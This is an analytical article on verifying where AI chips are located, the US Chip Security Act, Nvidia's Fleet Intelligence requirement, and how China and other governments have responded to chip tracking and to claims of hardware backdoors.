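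The method can show that a chip is near but not that it is far away. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Guangzhou, or it could be in Johor behind a slow connection. A slow answer therefore only gives officials a reason to ask questions. Near a border, the answer must arrive very quickly. Hanoi is about 130 km from China, so a landmark there would need its answer within 1.3 milliseconds, including the signing, to rule out China.

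The cost of location checks looks small. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* estimates under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The second figure matches Transformer's, which assumes 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. Both figures come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whose researchers favour the method, and nobody has run it on a large scale. But Nvidia could easily afford the servers even at ten times the estimate. It made $2.4 billion in three months of 2026 selling less advanced chips to China and the surrounding region, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

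### Chips that do not answer

A chip in a crate has no power or network connection, so it can't respond to a landmark. This is a serious gap, because smuggling typically happens in transit. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the institute, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally, relabels them and sends them to China. A location check can't track chips on that journey and can only show later that a chip never came online where it should have.

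This requires someone to keep a list of which chips should be where and to decide how long a chip may stay silent. Buyers can have honest reasons for leaving chips idle, such as an unfinished building or a stock of spares, and some chips break. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. If 60 of a company's 2,000 chips fell silent during a year, breakdowns at that rate would explain about nine.

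The same paper suggests a simpler check that also works on idle chips. Officials would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. The office would need secure storage, though, and staff who could tell a real chip from a replica.

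Someone with physical access to a chip and advanced laboratory equipment may also be able to defeat the location check. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* therefore proposes recognising chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. In a test on 24 of Nvidia's H200 chips, the software matched a single measurement to the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and made no mistakes when it could use the better of two. But each measurement took about 2.9 seconds, and if that time varied by 1 per cent, the error would be 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 km. The measurement would have to become much faster or extremely regular to be usable for locating a chip.

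### The Chip Security Act

The main proposal to make such checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives in May 2025, and Tom Cotton of Arkansas sponsored the Senate version. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists four Republicans and four Democrats as the original House sponsors.

The first version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. According to a copy published by the House China Select Committee, the checks could benefit foreign buyers by allowing "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to America's partners.

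On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The revision gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculated that any stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill became law. Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, assumed that industry pressure had caused the delay but gave no evidence.

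Huizenga also tried to attach the Act to larger legislation. He had drafted an amendment for this purpose in August 2025, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Huizenga (2026) offered a new text on 28 June, apparently for the House version of the annual defence bill. It sets out this timetable, counted from the day the Act becomes law:

1. Within 210 days, Commerce reports to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to propose, after studying their cost and feasibility.
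2. Within 270 days, it publishes draft rules.
3. Within one year, it requires every covered chip that anyone exports, or moves within or between foreign countries, to have a mechanism that can reliably show whether the chip has illegally gone to a "destination of concern". These are countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, and any others that Commerce adds.
4. Within two years, and then annually for three more, it reports on possible improvements, which it may then make compulsory.

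The June text defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include measures outside the chip. Commerce could accept regular inspections at the buyer's site, or regular assurances from a trusted company that it still has all its chips. It could also ask for delay-based checks with landmark servers, or anything else it thinks would work. A chip could therefore comply with the Act without an electronic location check. Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company in Ireland might only have to send in an inventory, while a little-known buyer in Malaysia might have to let a server test its chips every day.

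The June text gives Commerce more discretion than the committee's version did, judging by the passages Rehman quotes from the committee's version. The committee called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while Huizenga's amendment calls for it to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations. In the committee's version, the final rule "includes" a duty to report chips that fail the check, whereas in the amendment it "may include" one.

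Commerce could also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and could require the companies involved to supply this information. It could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other powers hadn't dealt with competition from foreign chips. For a waiver, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

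The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would cost the government $12 million by 2031 and require ten more staff at Commerce. Ten people could write rules and process licences but could hardly inspect data centres around the world, so chip companies, their customers and perhaps private auditors would do most of the checking.

By early December 2026 the Act had a good chance of becoming law. Eastland, citing anonymous sources, reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed on 3 December to include it in the final defence bill, as leaders of both chambers already had. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the past half-century. The sources said negotiators had made minimal changes to the Act and the two other China bills in the package, but Congress had not yet released the defence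 bill's final text or voted on it.

### Identity, location and remote disabling

In arguments about AI chips, people often conflate identifying a chip, locating it and disabling it. A location check depends on identity, because otherwise any computer in Johor could respond in place of a chip that had left Malaysia. But neither identifying nor locating a chip requires the ability to disable it, which would need a separate mechanism.

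Huizenga's June text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, "geofencing" (which makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area) or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. It does not forbid Commerce from requiring them, and another clause preserves Commerce's existing enforcement powers. A foreign buyer who fears a kill switch therefore gets some reassurance but no guarantee that the United States will never ask for one.

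Other bills before Congress deal with different problems. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, and Eastland describe them as follows:

| Measure | What it would control | Identity or location checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Diversion of exported AI chips | Yes, though Commerce could accept inspections or company assurances instead |
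| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sales of advanced chips to China and other countries of concern | None mentioned |
| Remote Access Security Act | Use of chips from abroad, over a network | None mentioned |
| MATCH Act | Sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment | None mentioned |

Neither account mentions a demand for remote disabling in any of these bills.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, covers the rental of computing power to Chinese companies, which a location check can't detect because the chip can stay where it should be. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 already restricts this by requiring a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. To enforce the rule, officials need to know who is renting the chips, so they have to rely on the cloud company's customer records.

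### Fleet Intelligence, from option to condition

While Congress was still negotiating, Nvidia introduced its own check, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as optional software for managing data centres. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia described it as a program that customers would install to monitor their hardware's health, integrity and inventory. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that it became generally available, free of charge, in May 2026.

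TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the program sends its measurements to Nvidia's cloud but only reads data and doesn't control the chips. Its code is open source, so customers can see what it collects, which Pentium III owners could not do with a program that read their serial number. It works on Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but offers cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine only on the last two. The H100, a Hopper chip that vendors have openly sold in Shenzhen despite the export controls, therefore lacks that proof. This seems to be a software decision, since the H100 has a signing key and researchers have used it in a prototype location check.

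The enrolment condition for official partners in Southeast Asia followed in early November 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that cited people familiar with the matter. Tom's Hardware relayed the story and added that Nvidia had reportedly removed half of the Asian companies from its list of pre-approved buyers and told cloud providers to keep at least 51 per cent of their computing services for customers outside China. These two measures may affect more business than the software does, because they determine who gets chips and who may use them.

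On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to neoclouds everywhere outside the United States, saying it wanted "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to meet three House committees behind closed doors the next day, and a public Senate hearing followed on 3 December (The Business Times, *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*). The timing suggests that Nvidia was at least partly trying to satisfy Congress.

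Within a year, a tool that had been optional for data-centre managers became a condition of doing business, without any new law. Intel, by contrast, first enabled the Pentium III serial number by default, then made it optional, and then dropped it.

### Who sees the data, and what Nvidia has not said

Press accounts differ on how the Bureau of Industry and Security will get the records for its audits. TecnoAndroid writes that customers will use the software to show the Bureau what they have and where. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, Nvidia will verify this during the Bureau's inspections. The difference would matter to a cloud company, because it would know what the Bureau had seen if it handed over the record itself, but might not know the Bureau had asked if Nvidia did so.

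Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about as many as one large AI data centre can hold. The figure comes mostly from the period when enrolment was voluntary, and a company sending chips to China would hardly have volunteered. It therefore shows that the software works on a fairly large scale, but it is almost no guide to how much smuggling the requirement will uncover. The share of chips sold to foreign neoclouds that now report regularly would be a better measure, but Nvidia hasn't published it.

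Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect or how it will check locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid. An earlier version of its tracking software combined measurements from the chips with network delays, but customers can't tell from this how large an error Nvidia would accept or what it would do if a chip sent no data for a month.

Nvidia hasn't disclosed penalties either. It could presumably refuse to sell a company more chips or end its partner status. Huang told shareholders in June that data centres built with smuggled chips would fail because they couldn't get Nvidia's help or repairs, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). If he is right, Nvidia can seriously harm a disobedient customer without a kill switch, by withholding support. But the lack of support doesn't seem to have deterred smugglers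 much, since American prosecutors allege that people linked to the server maker Super Micro helped divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

The dummy servers in that case also show why Nvidia and the Bureau can't rely on visits alone. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recounts that one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during the inspection. A replica with the right sticker can fool a visitor, but it can't sign a random number. Nvidia plans to use both methods and will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

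### Lawmakers and the industry

Supporters in Congress mostly argue from national security. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that if the United States exported advanced chips, it needed to be sure China's military wouldn't get them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Huizenga presented his bill as extending good security practices that companies already use. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, wanted every chip that leaves the country to be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The June text is narrower, covering only data-centre chips and letting Commerce accept alternatives to a tag.

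These arguments depend on diversion being common. Huang denied that it was in 2025, saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer contrasted this with a Financial Times investigation, which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. The evidence clearly favours the lawmakers, and Nvidia's new measures are hard to explain if the company still believes what Huang said. But the scale of smuggling doesn't show that location checks would stop much of it, since so much of it happens before the chips are switched on.

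Trade associations have concentrated on feasibility and cost. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others wrote to the Foreign Affairs Committee about what they called "burdensome" tracking requirements, asking for a full technical review before any legislation. They warned that the checks could cost too much and still fail. An industry group that includes Nvidia has also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland.

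The warning about feasibility looks mistaken, at least as a general claim, now that Nvidia requires customers to use its own tracking tool. The associations got part of what they asked for. Huizenga's June text makes Commerce study the technology and consult the industry before setting any requirements, though Congress would already have ordered Commerce to set them.

The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to cost private companies less than $214 million a year. It counted only what companies that don't need an export licence would spend on supplying information, because the law governing these estimates doesn't treat new licence conditions as a burden. The figure is therefore not an official estimate of what tracking would cost Nvidia or its customers.

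Another objection is that tracking could drive foreign buyers away from American chips, perhaps towards Huawei's. Nvidia never endorsed the bill in 2025, and Transformer attributed its resistance to fear of losing overseas customers' trust. Chinese officials had just questioned the company about backdoors, which it denied having. Nvidia has since taken some of that risk voluntarily. It may prefer a system it designs and runs to one that Congress imposes, or it may have decided that losing Washington's trust would be worse. The effect on sales is not yet known.

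Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location checks make sense only if the American government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and in 2025 it was relaxing some of its controls. His doubt looks weaker after the Commerce Department's November rule and the negotiations over the defence bill, but a later administration could still change course.

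### Customers and civil liberties groups

The neoclouds that have to install the software have said little in public, and Martin quotes none of them in his report on the requirement. They may be reluctant to criticise a supplier that decides how many chips they get. The closest to a customer's view comes from Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has a regional base in Malaysia.

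He was more worried about the Commerce Department's licences than about Fleet Intelligence. He said that honest Malaysian customers who had passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and he feared that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". He said that if promising to install the software helped his customers get a licence, "then, by all means, we're going to do it". He sells chips and doesn't run them in a neocloud, so his willingness is only weak evidence that the companies that would have to report would also be willing.

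Civil liberties groups are also absent from Martin's report and from Transformer's account of the dispute. The reporters may simply not have called them, so this is weak evidence that the groups have no objections. Still, the bill gives them less to object to than the Pentium III did. EPIC and its allies were defending home computer users, whereas Huizenga's June text exempts all chips in the United States and any not designed or marketed for data centres, so it doesn't cover household PCs. It also requires Commerce to prioritise confidentiality when it considers stronger mechanisms, and to allow for foreign privacy laws.

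The optional government record of each chip's location and user is the part most likely to concern them. The user would normally be a company, but the record could show which firms, universities or newspapers abroad have their own AI chips. Rehman wants to make the record compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty on AI. Rehman also wants inspectors to arrive at random or at very short notice, because a company that knows when they are coming can hide things.

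## How China and other governments have answered AI chip tracking

China objected to AI chip tracking before Nvidia required it of anyone. In July 2025, sixteen months before the Fleet Intelligence requirement, China's internet regulator demanded an explanation from Nvidia, citing American calls for tracking as one of its reasons. Chinese ministries have since protested loudly against American export rules, but as of early December 2026 they do not seem to have commented on Fleet Intelligence. Chinese authorities also discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips, probably more to help Chinese chipmakers than because they feared a backdoor.

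### The summons of July 2025

The H20 is a weaker AI chip that Nvidia designed for China after the United States tightened its export restrictions in 2023. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Nvidia then ordered 300,000 more H20s from its manufacturer, according to a Reuters report cited by Deutsche Welle. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the chip and submit supporting documents.

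Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) gives the regulator's two main grounds for the summons. Some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have "tracking and positioning" functions, and unnamed American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" was mature. Neither shows that the H20 had a backdoor. The lawmakers were proposing a future requirement, and a company can have a mature technology without putting it in a particular chip. The regulator had more reason to worry about tracking than about shutdown. Researchers had already used the H100, which belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H20, in a prototype location check.

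Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned on social media that manufacturers could use backdoors in foreign chips and devices to turn on cameras and microphones or to collect data. It suggested that people in classified jobs use Chinese chips and operating systems. Only part of this warning could apply to the H20, because an AI chip in a data centre has no camera or microphone.

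A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that three laws on data and network security let officials summon a company when they see a significant risk. The article puts the largest likely fine for Nvidia at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a very small sum for the company.

A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious than a summons. The regulator opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. Nvidia faced no such review when the regulator summoned it, and later press reports on the regulator's orders about Nvidia chips mention neither a review nor a finding that the H20 had a backdoor. The regulator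 would have had a strong reason to publish such a finding, although a security service might prefer to keep a flaw secret.

### Nvidia's denial and the Clipper chip

Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and that nobody could use them to gain remote control. In August it published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed at Washington as much as at Beijing. It argued that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who learned to use it could disable the hospitals, air-traffic systems and laboratories that depend on Nvidia's chips.

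The company's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while leaving officials a way to listen. Each chip had a serial number and a secret key, and two government agencies each held half of the key. With every call, the chip sent its serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Officials who obtained both halves of the chip's secret key could decrypt the call's key and use it to decrypt the call.

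In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the block had a checksum of only 16 bits. A user could try random blocks until the other phone accepted one, which took about 65,536 (2<sup>16</sup>) attempts, and then make calls that officials could not decode. The flaw did not let criminals listen in, so it is better evidence for Nvidia's claim that such systems fail than for its claim that they help hackers, though a central store of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves.

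The comparison works fairly well for a kill switch, since someone would have to guard the command that turns chips off. It works badly for a location check, because the landmark server holds only public keys, which a thief couldn't use to read a customer's data or stop a chip. But a foreign customer who distrusts Nvidia may not care about the difference.

Nvidia distinguished hardware controls from "optional software features, controlled by the user", and said it supported monitoring software that customers used with their knowledge and consent. Fleet Intelligence fitted this description while it was voluntary, but fits it much less well now that foreign neoclouds have to use it.

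The People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs", according to The Sun's *Nvidia H20 chips face security concerns in China says state media*. That demand is hard to meet because even if Nvidia showed inspectors its designs and the software inside the chip, they would still have to trust that the chips on sale matched what they had seen.

### What Chinese authorities told companies to buy

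On 10 August 2025 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, told readers they could choose not to buy Nvidia's H20 chip. The account called the chip "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe", according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025), and only the last of these three complaints relates to backdoors.

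ChinaTalk's *H20 Hate From Official China* summarises the backdoors the account thought possible. In hardware, someone could set the chip to shut down under certain physical conditions or alter the program that starts it. The account also worried about CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI programmers use, partly because it ties them to Nvidia. That is a fair complaint, but lock-in does not by itself give a supplier secret access to a customer's computers. The account described what Nvidia could do and did not claim to have found a working backdoor.

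Chinese officials were meanwhile advising companies more directly in private. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that they had sent notices to a range of firms over the previous few weeks discouraging use of the H20. The notices most strongly discouraged state enterprises and private companies from using it for government or national-security work.

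In September the regulator went further and told companies including Alibaba to stop testing another chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders for it, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Nvidia had also designed this chip to comply with the export limits. The first reports exaggerated the order's scope. The Financial Times initially said it covered "all" Nvidia AI chips but later removed the word, according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

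China also banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres in late 2025 to support domestic suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026), which relied on another outlet's account. Most of the information about the notices and orders came from anonymous sources, and Bloomberg's sources said the September decision was not public.

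### Whether the backdoor claims reduced purchases

Several Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips after the summons. By September they had said they would buy tens of thousands of RTX Pro 6000Ds, and some had started testing them with Nvidia's server suppliers. They stopped because the regulator told them to. The order, rather than fear of backdoors, therefore seems to have reduced purchases, at least among large technology companies.

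These companies still wanted Nvidia chips a year later. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reported that Chinese companies had bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards in 2026, mostly the RTX Pro 6000D and two other models. They had also ordered more than six million of a newer compliant card, at least twice as many as Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027. A rack of B300 chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China, reportedly sold there for $2.8 million that autumn, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere. Buyers are unlikely to have paid more than four times the normal price if they expected Nvidia to locate the chips and switch them off.

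Security may have had more influence on government purchases. The August notices were strictest about government and national-security work, where a backdoor would do the most damage. China's 1999 notice on the Pentium III had also imposed its strictest rules on government agencies and critical sectors. Officials who cared only about helping Huawei would have had less reason to single out sensitive uses. But a government that wants to support its own chipmakers also tends to start with its own purchases, because it controls them. Separate sales figures for government and commercial buyers might help distinguish the two motives, but none of the reports gives them.

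The September order is harder to explain by security concerns. Reports about it do not mention a suspected backdoor in the RTX Pro 6000D, and the order applied to commercial companies. The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases* attributed it to a wish to depend less on American technology. Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*, noted that the order came days after China found Nvidia in breach of its antitrust law, so it may also have been meant to pressure the company or Washington during trade talks.

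National pride could have contributed too. Geopolitechs observed that Chinese scepticism about the H20 had grown after two members of Trump's cabinet said publicly that it was far from Nvidia's best chip and that selling it would hold back Huawei. A Chinese official who wanted Huawei to grow could have opposed buying the H20 for that reason, even without believing that it had a backdoor.

China was limited in how strongly it could respond because it could not yet replace Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware estimated the 2026 supply of Chinese-designed AI chips at up to 3.5 million, about a million of them made abroad, and demand at far above 5 million. That left a shortage of at least 1.5 million chips. The real shortage was probably worse, since many of the domestic chips are slower than the ones Chinese companies prefer.

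Nvidia's sales figures are a poor measure of Chinese distrust for another reason: interruptions in supply would have reduced sales even if every Chinese buyer had trusted the company. The United States blocked sales of the H20 to China for about three months in 2025. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, including the more powerful H200, according to Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper.

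### China's protest against the November rule

China responded within a day to the Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. It also gives overseas data centres that serve Chinese AI companies 90 days to obtain licences, which means by 14 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

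Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", the latter meaning the enforcement of US law in other countries. According to Global Times, he accused Washington of interfering in China's normal trade with those countries and promised "necessary measures".

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead with new curbs on remote access to AI chips, and asked for talks. *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes no specific countermeasure. President Xi was about to host Trump at a summit in Shenzhen, and a trade truce was due to end in January, so the threat may have been partly a bargaining position.

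The two ministries complained that Chinese companies would find it harder to rent Nvidia's chips, but neither's reported statement mentioned backdoors or the safety of Chinese users. In 2025 the regulator had warned that the chips might be dangerous. These positions can be consistent, since a government may want to keep a foreign chip out of its own offices while letting a private company train a model on it in Malaysia. But a backdoor would expose the company's work too, and the ministries seem to have thought that risk worth taking.

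### No known answer to Fleet Intelligence

Chinese officials do not appear to have responded to Nvidia's announcement of 30 November. Reporters asked the foreign ministry that week about testimony to Congress by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had admitted that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China, but the ministry's answers were not about the tracking software. On 3 December it said that it was not aware of the details, according to Hindustan Times' *China says ‘not aware of specifics’ after Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips*. The next day Guo said that China opposed turning trade and technology into political and security issues, as JawaPos' *Pemerintah Tiongkok Respona Kesaksian Jensen Huang, Tolak Isu Teknologi Jadi Keamanan* reported.

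At least some of the Chinese press treated the announcement calmly. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), an article by a technology outlet on a large Chinese news site, warned readers not to mistake Fleet Intelligence for a built-in GPS tracker or a remote off switch. It also noted that Nvidia had not said whether the rule covered equipment customers already owned. The article quoted no officials, so it is not evidence of the government's view.

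China may have stayed silent because Nvidia's requirement applies to cloud companies abroad and was only four days old by 4 December. It may also have found complaining awkward, because it would have had to explain why it objected to software meant to show that chips sold to Malaysia are still in Malaysia.

The foreign ministry had also responded mildly to an earlier Nvidia measure. When reporters asked on 3 November about the company's reported limit on cloud providers' Chinese business, spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was not aware of the report. According to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, she added only that China hoped for fair treatment of companies from every country. The ministry may find it easier to criticise the American government than a supplier that Chinese companies still need. The regulator could still act later, as it did in 2025, when it summoned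 Nvidia more than two months after senators and representatives introduced the Chip Security Act.

### What the ministry's answers conceal

The foreign ministry said even less in its other answers that month. At a briefing on 13 November, a reporter asked whether the planned rule would break the trade truce. Mao said that China opposed the abuse of export controls, but she did not answer the question. Four days later Guo, asked about an American investigation of a Singapore company, said that China's position on American chips was "consistent" but did not say what the position was.

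Guo had used the same phrase on 9 November when asked about a report that 600,000 advanced Nvidia chips were in Hong Kong and that Chinese authorities were approving them for the mainland. 孟 (2026), in *外媒称60万块英伟达高级芯片即将被送往中国大陆，外交部回应*, records that Guo referred the reporter to "the competent authorities". Guo neither confirmed nor denied the report, but if it was right, the government was willing to let in many of the chips its regulator had warned about, or chips much like them.

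Chinese officials issued public security warnings about Nvidia, but they mostly told companies in private what to buy. Outsiders therefore don't know what reasons officials gave for particular purchasing decisions. The security concern was most likely both real and convenient, as it seems to have been in 1999, when Chinese PC makers told the ministry that domestic products were safest.

### The countries that host the chips

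Governments in Southeast Asia and the Gulf mostly want to keep buying American chips, and several have promised to help prevent diversion. In July 2025, two weeks before the Chinese summons, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips needed a permit and had to give 30 days' notice. The rule covers chips in transit, which a location check can't detect. But it relies on exporters to declare the chips, so smugglers can evade it by relabeling them.

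Singapore's government has said it is not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but does not accept companies using Singapore to evade them. In 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, according to Transformer. Charging fraud let Singapore act against suspected smuggling under its own law. A cloud company that deliberately gave Nvidia a false inventory might face a similar charge.

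Singapore is also investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company based there. Tom's Hardware says the United States is investigating it too. According to JawaPos, Huang told the Senate that Nvidia's staff had visited Megaspeed and found empty boxes that should have contained computers with Nvidia's chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Gulf governments have accepted American conditions fairly openly. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates promised to align its national security rules with American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. That November, the Commerce Department approved the sale of the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. Indonesia also agreed to cooperate on export controls, in a July 2025 trade framework with the United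 States.

These governments made all their commitments before Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory, and helping to catch smugglers does not mean agreeing to let an American company monitor data centres on their territory. But these countries could lose more from the rules on Chinese customers than from the software, because Chinese technology groups have been the biggest clients of Southeast Asian data centres. Under Nvidia's reported cap, an operator that signs new contracts with Chinese companies for 49 megawatts of computing must find other customers for at least 51 megawatts. A Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US".

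### Dependence in the European Union

The European Union has also been more worried about getting chips than about what they report. In January 2025 the European Commission objected to an American rule that would have limited some member states' purchases, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. In a joint statement with the United States that August, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and would work on security requirements "in line with those of the United States" to keep the technology from leaking to countries of concern. The statement makes a general European objection to checks on chips less likely, but it does not settle who should carry them out.

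European data centres may soon face the problem directly. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese AI company Moonshot has discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe, in talks held after the White House said the company had used such chips in Thailand. Tighter US controls in Southeast Asia would give Chinese customers a reason to look elsewhere, and American officials would then have a reason to ask European cloud companies for the same records.

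In a 2012 white paper on trusted computing, the German government said that federal agencies must have sole control of their computers. Fleet Intelligence only reads data, so it would not take control of a chip away from a European cloud company. But an agency that rented chips from that company would depend on a supplier that must report to Nvidia or risk losing access to new chips. Nvidia's requirement apparently doesn't cover American cloud companies, so the agency could avoid it by renting from one of them, but that would make the agency more dependent on the United States.
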